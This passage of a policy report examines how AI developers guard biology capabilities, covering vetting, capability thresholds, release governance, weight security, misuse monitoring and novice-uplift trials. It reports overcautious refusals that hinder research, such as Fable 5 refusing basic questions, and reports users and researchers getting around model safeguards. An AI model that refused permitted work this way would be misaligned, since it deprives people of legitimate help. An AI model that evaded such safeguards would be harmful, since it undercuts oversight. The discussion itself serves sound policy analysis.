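Carter and Butchello found similar concerns among the developers and biosecurity experts they interviewed. Measures of legitimacy tend to favour wealthy, established institutions over newer ones, particularly in the Global South. Several interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person, not an automatic check, to judge unusual applicants. An API can also widen access, because it lets a laboratory use a tool without owning powerful computers or employing a programmer.

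Vetting costs developers money too. Small organisations in NTI's case studies cited hosting bills, legal fees and staff time. A shared platform could spread these costs, but one run by the US government might put off foreign scientists. One interviewee said some researchers may hesitate to identify themselves for fear that their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

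### Capability thresholds

A company's *safety framework* is its published policy linking levels of model capability to required safeguards. A *capability threshold* is the level at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Before a release, staff test the model and compare the results with the threshold. If the model has reached the threshold, or staff cannot rule that out, the company must have the stronger safeguards in place before release.

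The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for biology. A model is *High* if it could meaningfully help a novice with basic relevant training to create a known threat. It is *Critical* if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the work using connected equipment without human intervention. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

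OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applied that level to all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest. OpenAI also treated GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as High and found it below Critical.

Models at the same level can have quite different safeguards. Automatic monitors can block answers from the general-purpose GPT-5.5, while GPT-Rosalind-5.5 relies mainly on customer vetting. The framework requires safeguards that are sufficient for each release, so someone has to judge whether a particular combination is good enough.

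Staff also need to decide which test results would be alarming. In one test, OpenAI asks the model to pick out proteins that bind to a target, and it proposes 50% correct answers as the level of concern. OpenAI reasons that errors accumulate over a long project. If five independent steps each succeed half the time, all five succeed only about 3% of the time. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed about 59% of the time. For a DNA design task, OpenAI set the threshold at beating a free design method in 80% of comparisons, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 fell well short. These thresholds give reviewers a fixed standard to debate, but no experiment shows that real danger begins there.

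Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do far greater damage. Anthropic built Claude's biology classifiers mainly against the CB-1 risk, with a broader version for Fable 5. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but said that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Whether that help crosses the threshold is a matter of judgement.

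Companies sometimes apply stronger safeguards before they know whether a model needs them, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that when the risk is unclear, "we want to bias towards caution".

### Who decides on a release

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and planned safeguards. Under the April 2025 framework, the group makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The chief executive can therefore overrule a group member who objects, leaving the board as the last check inside the company. OpenAI's system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 reports that the group approved the plan but does not mention whether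 anyone disagreed or what the board saw.

Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether to release a model. If they approved a release, they had to share the decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the board's members. Staff could report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and any company can likewise change a voluntary framework.

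In both arrangements, the chief executive weighs safety against a launch that the company may badly want. The board can correct a poor decision only if it hears about the disagreement in time, so recording objections matters as much as having a formal right to object.

The US government has also begun to influence releases. The German broadcaster DW reported that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 requiring federal vetting of the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before public release. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Also in June, the administration issued an export order restricting access to Anthropic's strongest models. According to DIGIT, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations only after the government approved the move on 26 June.

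### Model weights and staff access

Customer vetting does little to prevent misuse if an attacker can steal the model. A thief with its *weights*, the parameters it learned in training, can run it without any of the company's controls on its use.

Anthropic tightened its security along with its other safeguards in May 2025. It said it had more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the model weights. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Because weights are very large files, the limit gives staff time to notice a theft. At one megabyte a second, for example, copying a terabyte would take more than 11 days. Anthropic aimed these controls mainly at sophisticated criminals and other non-state groups, so the best-equipped governments remain a serious threat.

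A developer's employees may not need to steal anything if their jobs let them use a model with fewer safeguards. Developers therefore have the same insider problem as their customers and can use the same remedies, including access reviews and separate roles. A cruder restriction could come from the June export order, which DW, citing The New York Times, said could stop Anthropic's own employees in allied countries from using the models.

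Staff access matters more when an AI company runs its own physical laboratory, because the company is then both the model's supplier and the customer it would normally vet. Anthropic has built a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area, and one person familiar with the work said the company wants Claude to direct robots through experiments with limited human intervention. A spokesperson said human oversight remains essential for safety, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*.

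### Duties of other businesses

Anthropic sells Fable 5 directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A cloud host may know who is paying for an account when the developer does not, so it has to help trace and suspend users. A host can also find faults in a model's safeguards. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for finding software vulnerabilities, and DIGIT reports that this was the reason for the restrictions on the model. OpenAI avoids some of this complexity by not offering GPT-Rosalind through Amazon's Bedrock service.

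Anthropic plans to let business customers keep monitoring data on cloud servers they control. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. Both arrangements protect trade secrets and patients' privacy, but with either one, Anthropic may have to rely on a customer's cooperation when it investigates that customer.

A firm that builds a product on a model brings in users the developer doesn't know. OpenAI therefore bars customers from putting GPT-Rosalind into products for outside users. Companies do allow such products with general models, but the firm has to know its own users, keep the developer's safeguards working and act on suspicious accounts. This arrangement fails when resellers hide who their customers are.

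Makers of biological AI tools can use a licence to impose duties on users. Under NTI's framework, someone who downloads a level 2 tool may share it only with identified, legitimate users, and someone who receives a level 3 or 4 tool may not share it at all. Carter and Butchello suggest asking users to sign the licence instead of clicking to accept it, or keeping the weights on protected servers from which users cannot export them. Hosting platforms can help enforce such terms. Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models, already lets developers require users to register and accept a licence.

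Automated laboratories turn designs into physical products, and Carter and Butchello say that AI tools connected to these laboratories may need additional oversight. The laboratory's operator knows what experiment a customer wants to run, but an AI company may never learn this. The operator can compare each order with the customer's approved project and require a qualified person to approve anything unusual before the robots start.

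### Reporting suspected misuse

*Escalation* means passing a concern to someone with more authority or expertise. Inside a company, this may take minutes. Reporting a concern to the police or a government agency is harder, because the evidence is often ambiguous and a mistaken report could damage an innocent scientist's career.

Companies have wide discretion over escalation. Anthropic says it shared intelligence from its 2026 investigations with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". According to Leong, it did not publicly name the scientists in its biology cases because exposure could harm legitimate research. Some participants in NTI's project thought monitoring of biological AI tools could be linked to law enforcement for serious cases.

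California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an authority. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers harm that has already happened and loss of control over a model. A customer's worrying questions would usually fall outside it, leaving the company to decide whom to tell.

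### A flagged account, step by step

Suppose a vaccine company has 60 scientists with approved access to a model like GPT-Rosalind. The company's duties in this example follow OpenAI's biology research contract. That contract sets no deadlines for OpenAI's own staff, so the reviewers' roles, powers and deadlines are invented.

At 23:10 on a Tuesday, a classifier flags 14 exchanges from one scientist's account. The scientist's company has approval to study one virus, but the questions are about a more dangerous one. Answers from this model aren't blocked in real time, so the scientist already has them. The monitoring system opens a case file with the exchanges, the login records and the customer's approved application.

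An investigator on the night shift has two hours to make a first assessment. She sees that the questions do not match the application and that the login came from a new country, which could mean a stolen password. At 00:40 she suspends the scientist's account. She can do this alone because a short interruption for one user does little harm if she is wrong. Suspending all 60 users would need approval from the head of the safeguards team, and restoring an account takes two people.

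A biologist at the AI company reads the exchanges by 09:00. He finds that three answers could help with dual-use research, but sees no request for a weapon. The investigator then calls the vaccine company's named lead for insider threats. The lead now has reason to suspect misuse and must send a formal notice within 24 hours. She checks travel records, project approvals and the other users' activity.

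By late afternoon, she has an explanation. The scientist was travelling to a conference and used the model to help a friend at another institute with a grant proposal. Nobody stole the password, but the scientist broke the contract by using the model for an unapproved project. The friend's institute exists, but neither company can find out what the proposed work is for.

On Thursday morning, the head of safeguards meets the investigator, the biologist and a lawyer. They keep the scientist's account suspended, leave the other 59 open and give the vaccine company a week to show how it will prevent a repeat. The biologist wants to inform the government. The lawyer objects that the friend may have done nothing wrong. The head of safeguards decides to send the government's biosecurity contact a short report with the institute's name and the reason for concern, but not the friend's name. If the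 exchanges had described a plan to hurt people, the investigator would have called the police on Tuesday night without waiting for this meeting.

The case file records each decision, who made it and when, and includes the lawyer's objection and a copy of the report to the government. The company's safety group reviews the case that month, and the board receives a summary that includes the disagreement. If another customer later asks similar questions on behalf of the same institute, investigators can connect the two cases. If the vaccine company's agreement had barred the AI company from keeping conversations, the file would contain the flag and the login records but none of the 14 exchanges for the biologist to read.

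## Four views on how far company safeguards can be relied on

In the vaccine-company example, staff at the AI company decided whose access to remove, what to tell the government and what to put in the file. Specialists disagree about how far to rely on such an arrangement. The large developers treat their own safeguards as the main defence. Evaluators and governance researchers consider these safeguards necessary but want someone else to check them. Other specialists think the main defence should lie outside AI companies, at the firms that make DNA and in public health. Sceptics, many of them biologists, think the danger is overstated or unproven and that restrictions already hinder useful research.

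### The case for company control

A developer is likely to notice misuse first because it has information that nobody else has. It can test its model with the safeguards switched off and read the conversation logs. In the chikungunya case, the first sign of trouble was a request that Anthropic's classifier blocked. A health agency or police force would probably have had no reason to investigate.

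A developer can also change its safeguards without waiting for a legislature. It can close an account at once. Larger changes take longer, but still less time than amending most laws. Anthropic refined Fable 5's initial block on biology questions within several weeks by rewriting the classifier's rules, asking experts inside and outside the company to comment, producing new training data and retraining the classifier. The new version still blocks some requests that are very probably harmless, because they resemble dangerous ones. The company can widen or narrow this safety margin as it learns more. A fixed legal rule would have made it harder to start with a crude block and refine it later.

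Rules also become outdated because it is hard to know what to put in them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* compares several kinds of threshold. The computing power used to train a model would be easy to measure and write into law, but more computing power does not always mean more risk. A limit on the likelihood and severity of harm would address risk directly, but nobody can estimate those figures reliably. Most companies have chosen thresholds based on what a model can do, which are a better guide to risk than computing power and easier to apply than a direct estimate of harm.

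By May 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all published similar thresholds for biological risk. A model broadly meets them if it could significantly help people with limited scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources they have. The Forum calls this an emerging consensus. Supporters of company control see it as evidence that developers can agree on a standard through voluntary frameworks.

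The agreement is looser than it appears. The Forum acknowledges that "significant" has no settled meaning, so each developer has to judge how much help counts as significant. The companies also measured that help against different baselines. OpenAI used the tools available in 2021, Anthropic the online resources of 2023, and Amazon whatever is publicly available now.

The Forum leaves the choice of baseline open, but that choice can affect whether a model crosses a company's threshold. Suppose novices complete 10% of a set of tasks with the tools of 2021, 30% with today's free tools and 40% with a new model. The model adds 30 percentage points against the 2021 baseline but only 10 against today's, so it might cross one company's threshold and stay below another's. A current baseline shows what one more release adds, but it can hide a steady rise in what everyone can do. That rise is visible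 against an old baseline, though such a baseline becomes less realistic every year.

Developers do not claim that their safeguards are enough on their own. The Forum wants assessments of real-world harm to account for protections elsewhere in the supply chain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June 2026 that pharmaceutical companies already have rules for handling dangerous biological material and that "we can piggyback on those protocols", according to The Irish Times.

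On this view, whoever knows the most, sees misuse first and can act fastest should have the main responsibility. This argument works only if a developer will use these advantages for safety even when that means losing customers or delaying a launch.

### The case for outside checks

Supporters of outside checks doubt that premise because a company writes the test for its own model, decides what counts as a pass and earns money once the model is on sale. Even if nobody lies, staff who have worked towards a launch for months may read an ambiguous result as a pass.

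SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues for outside checks. Some developers already let independent organisations test their models for dangerous biological abilities, but access varies between developers, companies often decide what the tests cover, and nothing requires them to act on the findings. SecureBio works with AI companies as an outside tester, which gives it first-hand knowledge of these limits but also means it would benefit from a rule that required more testing.

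The "Mythos" in the title is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit weaknesses in important software. Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access so they could repair their systems before the model spread more widely. SecureBio considers this a success, but an improvised one, because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly.

The release of Fable two months later went less smoothly. Officials who feared that people could get round its safeguards raised their concerns informally. The Commerce Department then issued the June export order, reportedly giving Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew Fable worldwide. The department has since lifted the restrictions but can impose them again. This episode counts against officials as much as companies, because a lack of agreed tests and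 procedures can make it as easy for a government to overreact as for a company to do too little.

SecureBio expects a similar moment in biology to be harder to handle. Experts could describe in advance how a model would become dangerous in cyberspace, step by step, and a model can act directly on software. A biological threat also needs materials, equipment and laboratory work, so the danger will probably grow gradually, without crossing one clear line. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, which develops tests of AI models, told The Irish Times that he too anticipates a "Mythos moment" in biology.

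SecureBio proposes that the US government require independent biological testing of any model it buys or uses. Developers that submit their models for testing and address the risks found would get some protection from lawsuits. SecureBio also proposes standard tests, so that scores can be compared across models, and would limit advanced biological capabilities to verified users by default.

The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stresses that Anthropic acted voluntarily against the users in its five biology cases and that no legal guardrails protect against such use. If she is right, another company could have seen the same conversations and let them continue.

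### Panjabi's three triggers

Raj Panjabi, the White House's former top biosecurity official, wants governments and companies to agree in advance on what evidence would require action. The voluntary accord that President Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed in 2026 calls for stronger internal controls. Panjabi objects that it leaves the companies largely free to decide what those controls are and when a risk has become serious.

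Panjabi takes as his model a decision he faced in 2023. The White House Situation Room told him that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a remote Cambodian village. If the virus had begun to spread between people, the government would have needed to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days. His team had already agreed that sustained person-to-person transmission would trigger action. They compared records from nearby emergency rooms with those of earlier years and found no unexpected rise. He advised that President Biden did not need an immediate briefing.

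Panjabi says the trigger kept his team from dismissing a real emergency and from escalating a false one. He thinks AI has no similar trigger. Bill Gates has warned that AI crossed a threshold for biological attack this year. Panjabi agrees that AI crossed a threshold, but says no action followed because nobody had decided what the response should be. In October 2026, he proposed three triggers, each paired with an action.

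| Trigger | Paired action |
|---|---|
| Evidence that someone without advanced biological expertise used AI to overcome experimental problems that once required expert judgement | Independent evaluators attack models' safeguards before release, so that the public does not depend on voluntary company disclosures |
| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory | Developers of biological design tools add watermarks, hidden marks that identify a design's origin, and tools for tracing designs |
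| Proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous biological work | Screening expands at DNA suppliers, at laboratories that run experiments remotely for customers, and for benchtop DNA synthesisers |

Each trigger would be a sign that people are finding it easier to turn knowledge from an AI model into something physical. A model merely answering a dangerous question would not set off any of them because, Panjabi argues, someone with a research plan still needs DNA, equipment and a laboratory to carry it out.

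The triggers also differ from the capability thresholds in company frameworks. A company decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold, mostly based on tests it arranges. A DNA supplier or an automated laboratory could spot a worrying order even if the AI company noticed nothing.

Panjabi's triggers would be harder to observe than his flu trigger, which relied on data that emergency rooms were already collecting in 2023. A DNA supplier cannot tell that an order came from an AI tool unless the design is watermarked or the customer says so, so the second trigger cannot work reliably until watermarking is in place. Independent testing would help to detect the first. The word "substantially" in the third is as vague as "significant" in the companies' thresholds, and someone has to decide how large a reduction in hands-on experience would count, preferably before the evidence arrives.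 Panjabi wants screening to expand, but he notes that a bipartisan Senate bill on it has not moved since January.

### The case for defences outside AI companies

Every biological attack needs physical material, whether or not the attacker used AI. A check on that material can therefore cover attacks that use open-weight models, specialised tools or stolen models, none of which a frontier company can control. Defences that detect and limit outbreaks also help against natural diseases.

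In the War on the Rocks article *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, the virologist Jason Kaelber doubts that stronger safeguards on frontier models would do as much against biological threats as against cyberattacks. He argues that the AI systems that matter most for designing biological molecules are specialised tools, some of which his team uses. These cost far less to build than a frontier model, so their development may be harder to slow.

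Kaelber thinks the greatest change from these tools is in the share of designs that work. He estimates that the best success rate for proteins meant to bind to a target rose from about one in a thousand in 2022 to about half in 2025. A team testing 100 designs at the 2022 rate had roughly a 10% chance of finding even one that worked, while at the 2025 rate it would need two attempts on average. Small teams can now do work that used to require a large budget, which is good for medicine but also increases the number of people who could misuse the tools.

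Kaelber does not conclude that AI can invent a virus from nothing. When a Stanford team used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria, the surviving designs were all at least 92% identical to a known virus, and turning the designs into viruses took considerable manual work. He therefore sees the near-term danger as similar to that of natural pandemics and older weapons programmes, and considers the ability to counter known viruses the most important defence.

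For prevention, Kaelber favours checks on synthetic DNA because it is the only item an attacker would have to obtain that points to a particular type of virus. Hospitals and factories around the world use the other supplies every day. An attacker with a synthesis machine could avoid commercial suppliers, though this would be more expensive and difficult. Kaelber would consider export controls on these machines if countries do not introduce their own screening.

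Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, is much more alarmed than Kaelber, but most of the defences he proposes are also outside the model. He would control advanced DNA-synthesis machines and use AI to monitor every biology laboratory and its orders. He also wants early-warning systems in air and water, sterilised indoor air, research on making the human body more resistant, and teams ready to develop vaccines and drugs quickly. Smith admits he does not know whether all this would be enough. He wants the US government and AI companies to monitor laboratories without relying on China, but it is hard to see how they could then monitor the laboratories there.

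More generally, many of these defences are weak or do not yet exist. Kevin Esvelt, an evolutionary engineer at MIT whom Smith quotes, calls the current defences between digital designs and physical material "woefully inadequate". He also does not expect vaccines to hold against an adversary with good enough design tools. In the United States, screening by DNA suppliers remains largely voluntary, according to SlashGear's *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make*. Supporters can answer that this is a reason to build stronger defences. In the meantime, company safeguards are among the few barriers already in use, so their flaws matter even to people who would prefer to rely mainly on other defences.

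### The case that the risk is overstated

MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), a Japanese-language article on AI-designed weapons, reports that quite a few scientists think current measures are sufficient. Sceptics give several reasons, and someone can accept one without the others.

Claus Wilke's argument is about biology. He has designed viruses by computer and develops AI systems that design proteins. Belshaw quotes Wilke's essay at length in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*. Wilke accepts that someone may eventually use an AI-designed agent to kill hundreds of people, or perhaps a couple of thousand, but points out that a fertiliser bomb could cause harm on a similar scale without AI. He is "quite confident" that, for at least another few decades, nobody needs to worry about an attack that kills millions.

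His main reason is a trade-off between how deadly a virus is and how easily it spreads. Ordinary flu infects the upper airways and passes easily between people. H5N1 bird flu infects the lower lungs, which makes the illness more severe but limits its spread. Wilke says that combining the worst features of both would require basic research that scientists have not done, and that an AI system could not do this research without slow and expensive experiments. He thinks COVID, which killed millions but did not end civilisation, was close to the most harmful combination of deadliness and spread that a pandemic virus could have, because many infections were mild enough for people to ignore and pass on.

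Simon Wain-Hobson, also a virologist, emphasises the lack of data. In *Academics, it’s so simple. Do no harm*, he notes that the AI system behind the new bacterial viruses learned from 14,266 genomes from one group of viruses, yet most of the 285 genomes the researchers built were not viable. He says very little data would be available for a harder question, such as how an animal virus comes to spread between humans.

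Other biologists doubt that AI has changed much so far. Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, says that scientists could have achieved everything in Anthropic's five cases without AI. But he also says that AI brings such work within reach of more people and that the risk of discovering new ways to make viruses more harmful is "very real". Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the overall effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited but expects that specialised biology models could change this, according to the Greek outlet Enikos's account of a *New York Times* analysis.

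Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, objects to how Anthropic presented its cases. He told the journal *Science* that many of the experiments, if not all, were basic biology, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*. Researchers often study mutations already found in nature to learn how a virus spreads or causes disease. Andersen also worries that a company can decide for itself which research is dangerous and then "just shut it down".

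In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson rejects this defence of the researchers. He says that the users in all five cases tried to hide who they were and get round the safeguards, which conscientious scientists would not do. Secrecy is a reason for suspicion but does not prove that anyone was making a weapon. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said nobody could tell from the cases whether the work had any connection to a state weapons programme. He would want to see the researchers' publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding and other evidence about the country. This uncertainty supports Andersen's concern about companies acting as judges, even if Anthropic was right to close the accounts.

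In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist argues that all technology is dual-use, so anyone who wants to restrict a new technology should first show that its harms outweigh its benefits to an unusual degree. The author points out that the US government once classified cryptography as a munition. The author expects biology to advance gradually because researchers must keep collecting real-world data, which would leave time to respond to dangers as they appear. The author also thinks restricting American models would delay access to frontier capabilities by less than a year, because Chinese models are already available.

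The biologist then questions Anthropic's competence. They looked briefly at one of the company's public biology benchmarks and found apparent mistakes, including a question about a human organ that used data from mouse genes. They cannot inspect the company's private tests of weapons-related abilities, but see little reason to assume that those are better. The biologist concedes that some of these criticisms may be wrong. Readers cannot check the biologist's credentials because the post is anonymous, and its sponsor, Mechanize, serves frontier AI labs and wrote some of the essays the argument relies on.

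Anthropic acknowledges that the blocks hinder research, and cites the blood-pressure drug captopril to show how hard it is to separate beneficial work from harmful work. Scientists developed captopril by studying components of snake venom that cause blood pressure to crash. If a chemist pursued a similar idea today, Fable 5 would probably pass the toxicology questions to a weaker model. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, the blocks became a running joke, and one observer said that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

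Critics of the sceptics doubt that nature sets the limit. Richard Moulange, in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, rejects the common saying that nature is the world's worst bioterrorist. He points out that engineers already make materials much stronger than any in nature. That comparison shows that people can sometimes outdo nature, but not that anyone can overcome the trade-off Wilke describes. Esvelt has more direct grounds for concern. He says a language model combined facts from separate subfields to describe a type of biological weapon he had not known was possible. Outsiders cannot check this because publishing the details would be dangerous.

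Wilke and Panjabi interpret the facts about H5N1 bird flu differently. Wilke takes the fact that it has never caused the pandemic people fear as evidence that the trade-off holds. Panjabi emphasises that the virus does not *yet* spread efficiently between people, that roughly half of known human cases are fatal, and that one of Anthropic's banned users was researching how it adapts to mammals. If the trade-off is a firm limit, that user's project was much less alarming than Panjabi thinks.

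David Relman says scientists have no consensus on the level of risk. That is good reason for sceptics to distrust confident warnings, but not to be confident that the risk is low. Relman calls scientists and policymakers unprepared and wants them to proceed prudently. He also fears that a single serious mistake would destroy the public's remaining trust in science and medicine for years. If he is right, some caution now could protect the research that sceptics want to keep open.

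### How the views combine

Many people hold more than one of these views. SlashGear reports that executives from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have joined calls for Congress to require DNA suppliers to screen their orders. Amodei has also written that the government should be able to block a model if it presents unacceptable risks in light of an outside assessment. The developers that rely most on their own safeguards therefore also support at least some defences they don't control. Panjabi goes further and combines independent testing of models with screening of physical material.

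People who disagree about the size of the threat can also agree on public-health measures. Wilke recommends surveillance for new diseases, vaccination, research on vaccines and antivirals, and cleaner indoor air. These measures would save lives even if AI added nothing to the risk. Smith recommends much of the same, although he fears for the survival of humanity and Wilke regards AI superviruses as virtually impossible. When Smith debated the futurist Ramez Naam, Naam remained unconvinced that AI could produce a doomsday virus, but the two agreed much more once they turned to defences.

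Sceptics and evaluators both have reason to want more access to company tests. The anonymous biologist complains that outsiders cannot judge Anthropic's private tests. An independent evaluator might find that the tests are poor and that some restrictions are unnecessary, so external checks could lead companies to loosen safeguards as well as tighten them.

Wain-Hobson doubts AI's abilities but still favours strict rules. He wants to limit dangerous virology whether a person or a computer designed the experiment. He welcomed a recent US government policy that, as he describes it, prohibits researchers from turning AI-assisted designs into real pathogens.

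Some commitments cannot be combined. A company cannot have the final say on a release if a government can stop it. SecureBio's proposal to withhold advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default conflicts with the anonymous biologist's demand that developers and governments first prove the need for restrictions. Priorities can also conflict, since a legislature that trusts DNA screening most may put little effort into AI audits, and one that trusts company safeguards may see no urgency in passing a screening law.

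### Where the views part

These disagreements come down to five questions, and each view depends on particular answers.

- How much do models help an attacker? If they help very little, sceptics are right that broad restrictions cost more than they prevent. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing". A chatbot's help to a novice may tell us little about a design tool's help to an expert.

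- Do several imperfect safeguards add up to a strong defence? Supporters of company control need an attacker who defeats one safeguard to have real trouble with the next. If one method or one set of credentials gets past several of them, a long list of safeguards may offer little more protection than a short one. The same question applies to defences outside the company, such as DNA screening.

- Can anyone measure how well the safeguards work? Company thresholds and Panjabi's triggers both need reliable evidence of danger. Jasper Götting, who leads AI research at SecureBio, told The Irish Times that a jump in cyber capabilities is easy to detect, but that biology would typically require slow and costly laboratory experiments. SecureBio combines several computer-based tests into a single index, on which newer models generally score higher. A higher score alone does not prove that a novice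 has become more dangerous in a real laboratory.

- Will companies keep their promises when doing so becomes expensive? Company control depends on this most, because the power to improve a safeguard within weeks is also the power to weaken it within weeks. Supporters of outside checks expect commercial pressure to win eventually unless someone else can intervene.

- What can outsiders find out for themselves? When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards, it said it had checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. Users could see for themselves that the model answered more of their questions. They had no comparable way to see how many dangerous requests now got through.

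## How much help AI models give to a would-be attacker

The more a company's AI model could help an attacker, the stronger its safeguards need to be. An occasional failure does little harm if the model adds little to what a novice can already find online, but even a few failures could be serious if it can turn a novice into a competent virologist. Researchers have tested how much models help by comparing novices who were given AI models with people who had only the internet. The models made little measurable difference in laboratory work but a large difference on biology problems at a computer.

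### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hands-on studies used to be small. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes one such study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, where employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless marker molecule.

Active Site, a non-profit research organisation, ran a much larger study, a randomised controlled trial, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone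 first took a four-hour course in using language models.

Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but with a gene-therapy virus rather than a dangerous one. The organisers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. Staff judged the samples without knowing who had used AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial shows how much they could help a novice when those safeguards are absent, which may differ from the help available from the public versions.

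The researchers' main measure, set in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Most of the other results slightly favor AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI modestly reducing the chance of success or multiplying it by more than two and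 a half. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the overall pattern a positive trend, which is fair if it isn't taken as proof of an effect.

So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a model that doubled a novice's odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them.

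The industry helped pay for this trial. Hong and colleagues list the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, as funders. *Latest from the FMF* announced that the two organisations were funding a large wet-lab study of novices. It did not name the research team, but the design it described closely matches Active Site's, so the announced study is very probably this trial, in which case it is complete. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, though Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. Industry funding is a reason to scrutinise a result that suits the industry, but the researchers registered their main measure in advance and an independent statistician assigned the groups, which would have made it difficult to bias the outcome.

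### A large gain at the computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a study with no laboratory work. Researchers at the AI data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities gave 57 novices problems from eight biology tests relevant to biosecurity. Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one longer task, either with AI or without, and they had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

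With AI, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, since they label the interval around it (2.63 to 6.87) that way. The gain is large on either measure, and chance is a poor explanation for it.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about why virology experiments go wrong, novices with AI scored 27.7% and experts without AI scored 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may make the novices look better by comparison. On a molecular biology test, the experts outscored the novices, 32.5% to 25.3%.

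Models working alone usually did better still. On that molecular biology test they scored 49.2%, almost twice as much as the novices using them, so the novices often failed to get a good answer that the models could give, or didn't trust it. The novices were also overconfident. When those with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. In a laboratory, a confident mistake can ruin days of work.

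Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' protections, which they take as evidence that current safeguards barely hinder misuse. The figure doesn't support that conclusion, because it counts people who reported no trouble, and much of what they asked about was dual-use laboratory troubleshooting that a company may have decided to allow. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, deliberately leaves out overtly hazardous material. The figure does show that a novice could get a lot of expert-level help without being refused.

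### Why the results differ

| Task | Novices without AI | Novices with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Laboratory: growing human cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
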